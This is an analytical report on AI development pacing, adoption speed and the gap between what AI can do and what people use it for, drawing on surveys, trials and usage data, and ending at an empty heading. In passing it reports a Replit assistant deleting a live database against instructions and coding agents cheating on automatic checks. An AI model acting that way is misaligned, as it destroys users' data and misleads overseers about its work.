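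In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström says he thinks this is hopelessly little. He supposes that six more generations of models separate us from an AI that its makers can no longer stop. Six waits of 14 days would delay its arrival by only 84 days, even if no progress happened during the waits. He wants companies to stop unilaterally.

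Häggström also quotes a longer wait that Amodei would like the law to impose on all companies, initially 60 to 90 days. Over the same assumed six generations, this would total 360 to 540 days, roughly the lower half of the "extra year or two" that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment. By his own estimate, then, the legal wait could add enough time to matter, while the voluntary one would serve more as practice. The totals for both proposals are upper limits, since researchers can prepare their next experiments while they wait.

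Adoption takes even longer. A hospital that needs three years to bring in a diagnostic system gains little from a six-week delay. In the earlier illustration, where supervision grows by 15 units a year, six weeks adds fewer than two units, compared with a peak of 60 unsupervised units. Pacing would have to last for years, or apply to every generation of models, to make a noticeable difference to most institutions.

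### Who gains from a slowdown, and who sets the pace

A slowdown might also be good business. In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but observes that a slowdown would ease some of the leading laboratories' problems. Models have improved so quickly that several overhangs have formed, including the gap between what AI can do and what it is used for, and slower improvement would shrink them. Thompson rejects the safety argument's premise that we can foresee disaster well enough to plan around it.

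His observation fits the economics of agent frameworks. Thompson had argued that companies which build a model and its framework together would keep more of the profit, but he has since become less sure. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told him that Microsoft runs models from several companies in one framework of its own. A laboratory whose customers can swap its model for a rival's has to keep beating its rivals on quality, which is expensive. More time between models would let it earn back the cost of each one and build products that customers are slower to leave. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, also doubts that a costly race for the biggest model makes the best sales pitch. Rapid progress may have lost some of its appeal even for enthusiasts. Rao (2026) offers them the slogan "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast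 AI" in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*.

A company can have a commercial motive for supporting a good policy, but that motive is a reason to ask which parts of the policy the company would keep if they became expensive.

Dave Karpf, a critic of technology executives' manifestos, presses that question in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). He agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and believes Amodei means what he writes. But he points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing, and that his proposals would all benefit Anthropic. Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent for embedded evaluators, but bank supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators without that backing would depend on the company's goodwill. Karpf also asks who would pay them. Anthropic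 advertises entry-level jobs at around 400,000 dollars, and an evaluator who sits beside its engineers on a fifth of their pay will eventually apply to join them. He expects something like the relationship between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accountants who failed to expose its fraud.

Amodei's November essay partly answers Karpf's objection by asking for binding law. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which Amodei wants states to remain free to go further than a federal law in most areas and opposes any weakening of liability for harm. A company that wanted only convenient rules would be unlikely to ask for those. Mowshowitz supports both demands, though he still considers Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". But until a legislature acts, Karpf's objection stands, because Anthropic can shorten its 14 days whenever it likes.

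The objection applies equally to adoption. If Anthropic shouldn't decide alone how fast capability grows, OpenAI shouldn't decide alone how fast schools and clinics adopt AI. Liability helps in both cases, because a developer that has to pay when its carelessness harms a customer has a reason to hold back a bad model and to avoid overselling a good one.

### How a slowdown can shrink one overhang and enlarge another

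Critics of pauses have long warned that pausing creates an overhang, while Thompson says that slower progress would reduce overhangs. Both can be right, because the critics mean compute overhang and Thompson is writing partly about deployment overhang. During a slowdown, people keep finding uses for existing models, which shrinks the deployment overhang. Factories also keep producing chips, which can enlarge the compute overhang.

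Suppose, for illustration, that AI could do 100 units of work and people use it for 20. Without a slowdown, ability grows by 40 units a year and use by 20. A slowdown cuts the growth of ability to 10 units a year for two years and leaves the growth of use unchanged. During those two years, the computing power available for training doubles annually, but the largest training run stays the same size. When the slowdown ends, developers use all the available computing power and raise ability to the level it would have reached without the slowdown.

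| | Today | Two years on, no slowdown | Two years on, slowdown | Just after the slowdown ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work AI could do | 100 | 180 | 120 | 180 |
| Work people give it | 20 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Deployment overhang | 80 | 120 | 60 | 120 |
| Available compute, as a multiple of the largest training run | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The slowdown halves the deployment overhang compared with no slowdown, but the gap then doubles almost overnight. Supervisors have had two years with weaker models, which helps if they used the time to build tools and procedures, but they then face all of the delayed progress at once. In his 2023 statement, Altman used a version of this reasoning to argue for building powerful AI sooner, because less spare computing power would have accumulated and the final approach to powerful AI would be slower.

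The last column isn't inevitable, because developers could release the saved-up capability in steps. Unlike a pause with an end date, a law that limits the rate of progress, as Amodei proposes, would require this. The risk also depends on whether the chips are really spare. Thompson argues that agents consume so much computing power that the industry needs all the data centres now under construction, and Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes a shift from surplus to shortage in its title. Chips that are serving customers can't be used for training unless their owner turns customers away. Wider adoption during a slowdown would therefore keep the compute overhang smaller, but it would also create more AI activity to supervise.

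The slowdown might also speed up adoption, because a firm that has been waiting for the next model has less reason to wait if that model is two years away. The table does not include this effect. If it occurs, use would rise faster during a period that people expected to be calmer.

### Staged access

A middle option between speeding adoption and slowing capability growth is to give some people a new ability before others. Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher and former OpenAI board member, set out the reasoning in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025). The first model with a dangerous ability is very expensive to build, so few organisations have one. Costs then fall, other developers catch up, and eventually almost anyone can get the same ability. Toner calls the time in between an "adaptation buffer". She doubts that governments can stop the spread without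 very intrusive controls, and thinks they should use the buffer to prepare.

Anthropic did something close to this in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, the company first released the model only to selected organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had comparable tools. Amodei later wrote that the model had disrupted cybersecurity worldwide, and described the machinery of government that must respond to such risks as "slow and rickety".

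Staged access is a compromise that deliberately keeps the gap open for the general public while quickly closing it for people whose work makes everyone else safer. It suits software security particularly well because a few specialists can fix a flaw once and send the fix to millions of machines, though the machines' owners still have to install it.

The buffer lasts only until somebody else builds an equally capable model and releases it freely. Suppose the leading developer is nine months ahead of the first such rival and defenders need eight months to prepare, so they finish with a month to spare. If the leader alone delays its model by six weeks, the rival's model still arrives on the same date, and defenders finish late because they have only seven and a half months. A slowdown by one company can thus shorten the period that staged access depends on, which is a practical reason why Amodei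 insists that the later steps of his plan cover the whole industry.

Someone also has to choose who gets access first. The chosen organisations gain a commercial advantage as well as a defensive one, and a small hospital is unlikely to be among them even though attackers may well target it. Specialists also cannot do all of the preparation for everyone else. A software company can repair the hospital's records system remotely, but the hospital's own staff have to learn how an agent fails on their wards, and they can start only when they have one to work with.

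## The view that adoption is too slow for a sudden closure

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think that this kind of local learning will keep AI from spreading suddenly, in hospitals and almost everywhere else. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that AI will transform the economy over decades. Their forecast still allows for very large effects, since they compare AI with electricity and the internet.

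### Why a jump in ability may not reach the economy

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a research result to an economic effect into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption and diffusion come next, and diffusion may require new habits, laws and ways of running a firm. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan assigns a different measure to each stage: benchmarks for methods, studies of how much users benefit for products, surveys for early adoption, and economic indicators for the long adaptation afterwards. A record benchmark score is therefore evidence about the first stage only.

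Even if AI methods advance suddenly, product development and adoption each add a delay. Self-driving cars improved through repeated rounds of driving and data collection, much as the program AlphaZero mastered chess by playing against itself. The cars took more than two decades, compared with hours for AlphaZero, because safety limited how much each new version could drive. Adoption is slow too because much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so each sector, and sometimes each firm, may have to work out separately how to use AI. Privacy rules limit how much they can learn from one another's data.

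The delays are longest where mistakes are most serious. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of these systems used decades-old statistical techniques. More complex models are harder to test. For example, a tool from the medical software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of its success in the tests came from flagging patients whom doctors were already treating. Laws such as the European Union's AI Act add further checks.

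Narayanan and Kapoor expect governments to regulate new high-stakes uses as they appear. Their example is the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market fall in which automated trading probably played a part. The crash led to new circuit breakers that halt trading, but by then automated trading had already spread.

Outside high-stakes work, the main delay is reorganisation. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, electric generators were common but did not show up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from electric power at first. The large gains came when they redesigned whole factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed hiring and training. They had to discover these arrangements by experiment, industry by industry.

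The comparison is weaker in one respect, because a factory owner had to buy motors and rebuild, while an office can use AI on computers it already owns. Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this. In September 2025 they wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that people once had years to get used to the internet before they bought a computer, because computers were expensive, and that AI users have no such delay. They think this has made diffusion only slightly faster, since changing how people work takes most of the time.

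### Ability that nobody can rely on

Some of the apparent overhang may not be usable. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a "capability-reliability gap" between being able to do a task and doing it dependably. If an agent can book a trip correctly but sometimes books the wrong month, its user has good reason not to give it a credit card.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured this gap with twelve metrics, grouped under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Consistency means behaving the same way when repeating a task. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, its outcome consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Two agents with 50 per cent accuracy can therefore have opposite scores, if one always completes the same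 half of its tasks and the other has an even chance of succeeding at each. The owner of the first agent knows which tasks to give it.

Robustness means that the agent copes with small changes, such as a reworded request or a tool that times out. Predictability means that its stated confidence matches its results. The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an agent that behaves well 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1 per cent would still have a good average.

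They tested 15 models, released over 24 months, on two benchmarks. Accuracy rose steadily while reliability improved only a little, and the leading developers' models scored similarly. Princeton's *Key Findings*, a summary of the results, reports moderate gains in highly structured settings and barely any on open-ended tasks. The models released in autumn 2026 came too late for the paper, so the gap may have narrowed since.

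Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* also reports that agents succeed in at least one of several attempts substantially more often than they succeed in all of them. If an agent completes a task 70 per cent of the time, its chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts is 1 − 0.3⁵, or 99.8 per cent, while its chance of succeeding all five times is 0.7⁵, or 17 per cent. The higher figure matters to a mathematician who needs one correct proof and can check it, and the lower one to a payroll department that needs every month to be right.

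A surge could be much less dangerous if firms hand over only the work that AI does dependably. In the earlier illustration, AI could do 100 units of work and people gave it 20. Suppose it can do only 50 of those units dependably, and firms refuse to hand over the rest. A one-year surge then raises use from 20 to 50 units, while the amount of work people can supervise grows from 25 to 40, so unsupervised work peaks at 10 units instead of 60.

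But firms do not always refuse to use unreliable AI. Rabanser and colleagues cite two systems that were already in use, an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it and a New York City chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice. Unreliable agents also need more supervision for each task. Suppose an agent processes 100 invoices and gets ten wrong. If it marks 15 as doubtful, including all ten errors, a reviewer has to read only those 15. If its confidence is no guide to its errors, the reviewer has to read all 100.

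Low reliability might also delay a surge instead of preventing it. If a thousand insurers would each let an agent settle small claims once it made fewer than one error in 500, a modest improvement could lead them all to adopt it at about the same time. Insurers would probably set different limits, though, and the slow gains that Rabanser and colleagues measured make a surge less likely for open-ended work. A surge is harder to dismiss in structured work, where reliability has improved more. AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*, a post announcing the research, tentatively offers low reliability as one reason why agents have had only gradual economic effects despite high benchmark scores.

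### The same forecast with faster progress

Rapid progress in 2026 has not changed the forecast. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit how fast it transforms society. Similarly, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in the September 2025 newsletter that neither a disappointing model nor a new breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their view. The argument can therefore be settled by evidence about adoption, but not by news about what models can do.

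Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. They ask whether computer simulation and reformed regulation could make drug testing faster, and they have founded a research organisation, STABL, to study such bottlenecks. They consider institutions a source of stability that also needs serious reform. If the reforms succeed, some of the delays behind the forecast of slow adoption will shrink. That is a reason to strengthen safeguards at the same time, and they want society's ability to withstand and recover from harm to become central to managing AI risk.

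They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. When they first tested whether agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. If firms mainly give AI work that is easy to check, supervising it will be easier than the total volume suggests, although coding agents have already learned to cheat on automatic checks.

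The research tests also bear on whether AI can improve itself. In a footnote to the September 2025 newsletter, Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that AI improving itself would make this more likely. Amodei believes such self-improvement is already speeding up AI development. The rejected papers are evidence that an important part of research still needs people, but they do not show how long that will last.

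Kevin Scott, whose company sells AI, gives similar reasons for doubting that better models will lead to very fast deployment everywhere. In the June talk that Microsoft reported, he said that AI improves fastest where results come back quickly, as in programming. A model can propose a particle physics experiment, but running it takes expert labour and extremely expensive equipment, and there is no convenient way to feed the result back into the model. Even in software, most real products have to fit existing systems and rules, unlike the prototypes Scott can build from scratch with a coding agent. He said that "scaling up an AI model" will not make these problems disappear.

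Scott also called autonomy "a little bit of a pipe dream", arguing that there will always be human oversight. This is his weakest point, because programmers can already turn off the approval step in tools such as Claude Code, and the oversight that remains may not be enough.

### A school trial in which access did not lead to use

A randomised trial in Tennessee shows that the gap can stay wide even when an organisation provides a tool, time to use it and a teacher to help. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied Khanmigo, an AI tutor that comes with the online lessons of the non-profit Khan Academy. Khanmigo asks questions and gives hints but is set up not to give answers.

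The trial ran for two school years in 18 middle schools. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo during daily remedial maths sessions of 25 to 40 minutes. In total, 28 grade groups used the tutor. The other 25 continued their usual remedial lessons, which in 14 of the schools included different maths software for at least some sessions.

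Students in the chosen grades practised on the platform for about 30 minutes a week. Each term, their maths scores rose 1.3 national percentile points more than those of the other grades. Over a year, the gain was 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations, and the researchers estimate a gain of 0.14 for a student who took part actively all year. Khan Academy without AI produces similar gains, according to earlier estimates. The trial cannot separate the tutor's effect from the platform's, because students received both together.

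Of the 563 students covered by message records from the second year, 96 per cent wrote to Khanmigo at least once. But the median student did so on only a third of practice days and in 17 per cent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Of all the messages, 14.5 per cent contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning, 39.4 per cent were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, and 24.2 per cent were clicks on suggested prompts. Philip Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat, an education news site, that the tutor is ready for a keen student who wants one, but that most students do not use it that way.

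In January 2026, Khan Academy made its AI tutor open automatically soon after a page loaded. Oreopoulos and Low detected no change in how often students wrote to it.

A different change of default did increase use. AI as Normal Technology reported that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of its users chose one on any given day. OpenAI then released GPT-5 with a switch that selected the model automatically, and use of the reasoning models rose dramatically. Users did not have to learn anything or change their habits, whereas students using Khanmigo still had to think of something to ask.

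Most agents that do whole tasks are closer to the automatic switch. Once a manager has connected an agent to the company's invoices, it can process thousands of them without any effort from the clerks who used to process them. Companies also have a stronger reason to use AI than teenagers in compulsory remedial maths do. The trial is therefore good evidence that people neglect tools that demand effort, but much weaker evidence that they would neglect software that removes it.

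### The reply from the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances extremely fast, wrote *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* in the summer of 2025 as a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. The group argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked only at the most cautious adopters, and that the most aggressive ones will determine how fast AI is adopted.

According to the AI Futures Project, many people use AI without their institution's involvement, and often against company policy. The group thinks this is possible because a general system that understands ordinary language fits into existing work much as a human assistant would. A hospital that bought a sepsis predictor in the 2010s needed meetings, a large contract, technicians and training sessions, while a doctor today can type a treatment plan into a chatbot and ask whether anything is missing.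 The group cites one study which found that 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another which found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. In a survey of government employees, 51 per cent used AI daily or several times a week.

These figures, from 2024 and 2025, count people who use AI but show little about what they use it for. AI as Normal Technology responds by citing an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. About 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent in 2023. The difference between 12 and 76 per cent is too large for the two surveys to be measuring the same practice. A second opinion is also a fairly safe use, since an unreliable system can still catch a doctor's mistake, and the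 doctor remains liable for the decision.

So the examples are better evidence of wider use than of greater autonomy. A lawyer who asks a chatbot for precedents can look them up before filing, although some lawyers have cited cases that do not exist. But unofficial use is hard to supervise. A hospital cannot monitor conversations it does not know about, and its official figures may show almost no adoption while its doctors consult AI every day. Slow approval can therefore leave AI use less supervised than a quick, imperfect official scheme would.

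The AI Futures Project also objects to measuring AI's importance by time spent. Narayanan and Kapoor had cited an estimate that generative AI accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of American work hours in August 2024. The group replies that a single session can matter a great deal, and gives the example of the suspicion that American officials used a chatbot to work out tariff rates in 2025, which the government denied. Even if the suspicion is wrong, a few minutes of AI use could influence a decision that affects whole industries while adding almost nothing to the hours counted.

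### Average adoption and the fastest adopters

Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides consider different adopters. The history of electricity, the share of work hours and the Tennessee medians describe typical adopters, so they are good evidence against a sudden change across the whole economy. But the AI Futures Project's forecast depends mostly on AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation, know how to use their own models and can start as soon as a model works. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI from their analysis, so their argument is not evidence that armed forces will adopt AI slowly.

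Average adoption across an economy can rise slowly even when the gap closes suddenly in one sector. Suppose an economy has 20 sectors of equal size and AI does 10 per cent of the work in each. Over one year, AI's share rises to 90 per cent in one sector and 11 per cent in the other 19. The average rises only from 10 to about 15 per cent, which looks gradual. But the sector that changed has nine times as much AI work to supervise, and it cannot easily borrow reviewers from the others, since someone who checks medical records is not qualified to check a trading system.

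Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to affect different sectors on different timescales, and they concede that adoption could be so rapid that regulators would be unable to intervene until it was too late. As of 2025, they had seen no rapid adoption in consequential tasks, even where regulation did not hinder it. They called the adoption rate of new applications a key thing to track.

Outside the AI companies, software development is the civilian sector where such a jump in AI use is most likely. Programmers get results quickly, can test much of what an agent produces, and can often install a new tool without asking a regulator. Other sectors also use the software they write. A hospital may spend years approving an AI system for diagnosis while its records system already runs on code that an agent wrote. Strict rules on high-stakes uses may slow the use of AI in patient care without much slowing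 its use by the hospital's suppliers.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to restrain careless adopters, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. Waymo, a cautious self-driving car company, did well, while its more aggressive competitor Cruise fell behind, partly because it lost its licence. But they recognise that this works only when people can trace the harm to its source. People can easily link a crash to the car, but researchers still dispute how much harm social media has done. If an AI agent deletes a customer's database, its maker will probably lose business within days. If it instead introduces small errors into thousands of credit records, many lenders may adopt it before anyone traces the errors to it.

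## How large the gap is

Much of the dispute about slow adoption is about surveys that count AI users, but these surveys show little about how much those users let AI do. The companies that sell AI can measure this more directly, because they can see how long their agents work before stopping, how often people step in and what kinds of task users hand over. Anthropic analysed such records in the February 2026 study that gave deployment overhang its name.

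### How much freedom users give Claude

The study drew on sessions in Claude Code and on traffic from Anthropic's public API, through which other firms build Claude into their products. Claude Code is Anthropic's own product, so the researchers could follow each session from beginning to end, but people use it overwhelmingly for software. From the API, the researchers took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running a program or sending an email. The sample covers thousands of customers in many fields, but the researchers couldn't link separate calls into whole jobs.

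A turn in Claude Code lasts from when Claude starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. Nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed about the same, so all the visible growth came from a few very long turns.

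Users give Claude Code more freedom as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it work without any manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share is over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupt more, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic attributes this to people watching for trouble instead of approving each step. The reasons for interrupting only partly fit that explanation. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32 per cent supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17 per cent happened because Claude was slow, had hung or was doing too much, and 7 per cent because the user had enough help to go on alone.

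Claude also stops to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not stop at the right moments.

In the API sample, people supervised harder tasks less. A person had some part in 87 per cent of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67 per cent of calls on highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Across the whole sample, 73 per cent of calls appeared to have a person in the loop, and 80 per cent came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Only 0.8 per cent of calls, or about 8,000, appeared to take an irreversible action, such as sending an email to a customer.

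Claude did the classifying. The researchers checked by hand and found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the involvement figures are upper limits. Anthropic also couldn't tell real actions from simulated ones, and believes that many of the riskiest actions were security tests.

### Does steady growth prove an overhang?

Anthropic argues that there is an overhang because the length of the longest turns rose smoothly across model releases. If the models' ability had been the limit, each new model should have produced a jump. Anthropic suggests that heavy users were coming to trust the tool and trying more ambitious tasks, and that Claude Code itself was improving. If improvements to Claude Code were the main cause, the smooth rise doesn't show an overhang. Claude Code is an agent framework that Anthropic improves daily. When a better framework lets the same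 model work for longer, the whole system can do more, so the shorter turns of October may have been all that October's system could manage. Growing trust and ambition are better evidence of an overhang, because they change only what people ask for. Anthropic could not measure these causes separately.

The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. The models had not got worse, so the fall supports Anthropic's view that something other than ability was setting the length. But it also shows how much the figure depends on who is using the product. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February. If the new users took as many turns as the established users but no very long ones, the longest one in a thousand of all turns would be the longest two in a thousand of the established users' turns. The minimum length to be in that group would be lower, so the figure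 would fall even if nobody changed their habits.

The user base was also growing quickly in the autumn, so by the same arithmetic, established users' longest turns may have lengthened by more than the published figure. Anthropic's other suggestion would have the opposite effect. People may have spent the winter holidays on hobby projects and then returned to more tightly defined work, so the January peak may partly reflect projects where nobody minded leaving an agent alone.

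Anthropic sees another sign of an overhang in its own staff's sessions. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This is weaker evidence, because people would also intervene less if Claude Code had simply become better at the work. The smooth rise and the later fall make it likely that some heavy users in late 2025 gave Claude Code less freedom than it could have used, but they don't show how much less.

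### Why minutes of work and time horizons can't be subtracted

METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50 per cent chance of success. Anthropic set this beside a 99.9th percentile turn of about 42 minutes, but warned that the two figures are not directly comparable. The difference of more than four hours is therefore not a reliable measure of the overhang.

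A time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent that works seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes, so a 42-minute turn might use the model's whole horizon. A turn also ends whenever Claude asks a question. If Claude stops to ask three questions during a five-hour task, Anthropic's data shows four short turns.

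METR's figure also has a success rate built into it. To find a horizon, METR fits a curve that predicts success from the time a skilled person needs. In simplified form, the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. If k is 1, a model with a horizon of 27 hours has an 80 per cent chance of success on a task that takes a person 6.75 hours, and a 99 per cent chance on one that takes about 16 minutes. The value of k is only for illustration, and METR doesn't report 99 per cent horizons because they would require many more tasks. But the example shows how the same model can seem ready for a day's work or for a quarter of an hour's, depending on how many failures its owner will accept.

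METR's current figure for the time horizon of public models is up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). On METR's tasks, which are largely software, horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. In a November 2026 LessWrong post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler recalculated METR's results while allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, putting a 27-hour horizon anywhere from about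 12 to 62 hours. The longest tasks are the hardest to calibrate because few people have completed them. In the suite that METR (2026) introduced in January, only five of the 31 long tasks had measured human times.

The difficulty of multiplying a horizon by a given factor also depends on where it starts. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Outside that range, it rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten.

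METR's tasks are also cleaner than most paid work. They are self-contained, and a computer can score them. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee without background knowledge could do in two hours. Models do less well when the work needs judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. But METR describes recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it.

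### Tasks people hand over, measured in human time

OpenAI's figures for Codex, its programming agent, are closer to METR's unit because they estimate how long a person would need to do the work users request. *How agents are transforming work* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that by May, 80.6 per cent of sampled individual users had made at least one request for work that would take a person more than 30 minutes. The share was 70.2 per cent for work of more than an hour and 25.6 per cent for work of more than eight hours. This last share had grown fastest since December, from a low base.

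A quarter of these users had therefore tried to delegate more than a full working day. In the same month, METR warned that its task suite could no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the most ambitious requests were not far from the limit of what it could test. That is hard to reconcile with a very large gap among keen programmers. But a single request was enough to put a user in this group, and the AI may not have completed the task. The task lengths are also estimates, made by an AI model from the records of 0.1 per cent of users, and OpenAI calls the results directional rather than exact.

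Staff at the AI companies use AI much more. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, agents had worked fewer total hours than people. At customer prices, the median researcher was using more than 600 dollars of agent work a day, and the top tenth more than 7,000 dollars. These researchers have cheap access, expert knowledge and colleagues who build the tools, so they are about as close to full use as anyone is likely to be.

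### What "seven times" measures

OpenAI's headline estimate of the overhang compares users with one another. Measuring use of the models' "thinking capabilities" in reasoning tokens, OpenAI found that power users on its Plus plan, at the 95th percentile, use seven times as much as the median Plus user. They use almost three times as many reasoning tokens per message, and presumably send more than twice as many messages. The average OpenAI employee uses 15 times as much as the typical subscriber, even without counting Codex.

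This ratio measures how unevenly subscribers use the product, so it would still be seven if all of them doubled their use. It also can't show how much a typical user could usefully delegate, because a subscriber who plans meals may have no problem that needs long reasoning. OpenAI acknowledges that the comparison is an imperfect proxy and doesn't capture the ceiling of what its tools can do. It argues that the real overhang is larger, since the figures exclude its most expensive plan and its API, where the most advanced use happens.

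### The tasks AI could do and the tasks it does

Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, a study for Anthropic, compared what AI can do with what it is used for across the American economy, using a database of the tasks that make up about 800 occupations. They measured ability with ratings that other researchers made in 2023. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could make it at least twice as fast, 0.5 if that would require additional software, and 0 otherwise. They measured use by checking which of these tasks appear often enough in work-related conversations with Claude, and gave more weight to jobs where people spend more of their time on those tasks.

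In computing and mathematical occupations, the theoretical score was 94 per cent and the observed coverage 33 per cent. Office and administrative work had a theoretical score of 90 per cent. Among individual occupations, observed coverage reached 75 per cent for computer programmers and 67 per cent for data entry clerks. Thirty per cent of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, had no coverage.

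The 61-point difference in computing is the most direct published comparison of ability with use, but it overstates the gap for two reasons. First, the researchers gave full weight to tasks that Claude performs automatically and half weight to those where it assists a person. If every programmer used Claude for every suitable task but always as an assistant, coverage would reach only about half its maximum. Second, the data leave out everyone who does the same tasks with ChatGPT or Gemini.

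The age of the ratings has the opposite effect, because they reflect what language models could do in early 2023, before agents could work for hours. The true ceiling is probably higher in many occupations. The ratings also measure only whether AI could speed up a task, so a high score doesn't mean that AI could do the work alone. For example, a lawyer who drafts contracts twice as fast with AI would still have to read them.

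Massenkoff and McCrory give several reasons why use falls short, including the limits of the models, legal constraints, missing software and the need for a person to verify results. For example, the raters considered authorising drug refills fully suitable for a language model, but the researchers had not seen Claude doing it. Claude may well be able to process the request, but the law limits who may authorise the drug. Until the rules change, such a task will remain in the overhang however good the models become.

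Official statistics on business use are usually based on whether a firm uses AI at all. They can measure how many firms have yet to start, but the figure will level off once most have started, even if those firms go on to delegate much more work to AI.

The measures therefore answer different questions, and each can change for reasons that have nothing to do with the overhang.

| Measure | Question it answers | What could change it while the overhang stayed the same |
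|---|---|---|
| Longest Claude Code turns | How long does an agent work before it stops? | A faster model finishes the same task sooner |
| Time horizon | How hard a checkable task can a model complete half the time? | A new set of test tasks |
| Codex users with a request of over eight hours | How many people have tried to delegate a day's work? | One experiment that a user never repeats |
| Reasoning tokens of heavy and typical users | How unevenly do subscribers use the product? | A few enthusiasts leave for another plan |
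| Theoretical and observed task coverage | In which kinds of work do people use Claude? | Customers switch to another company's model |
| Share of firms using AI | How many firms have started? | A single employee opens a chatbot |

### How much of the gap is unreliability

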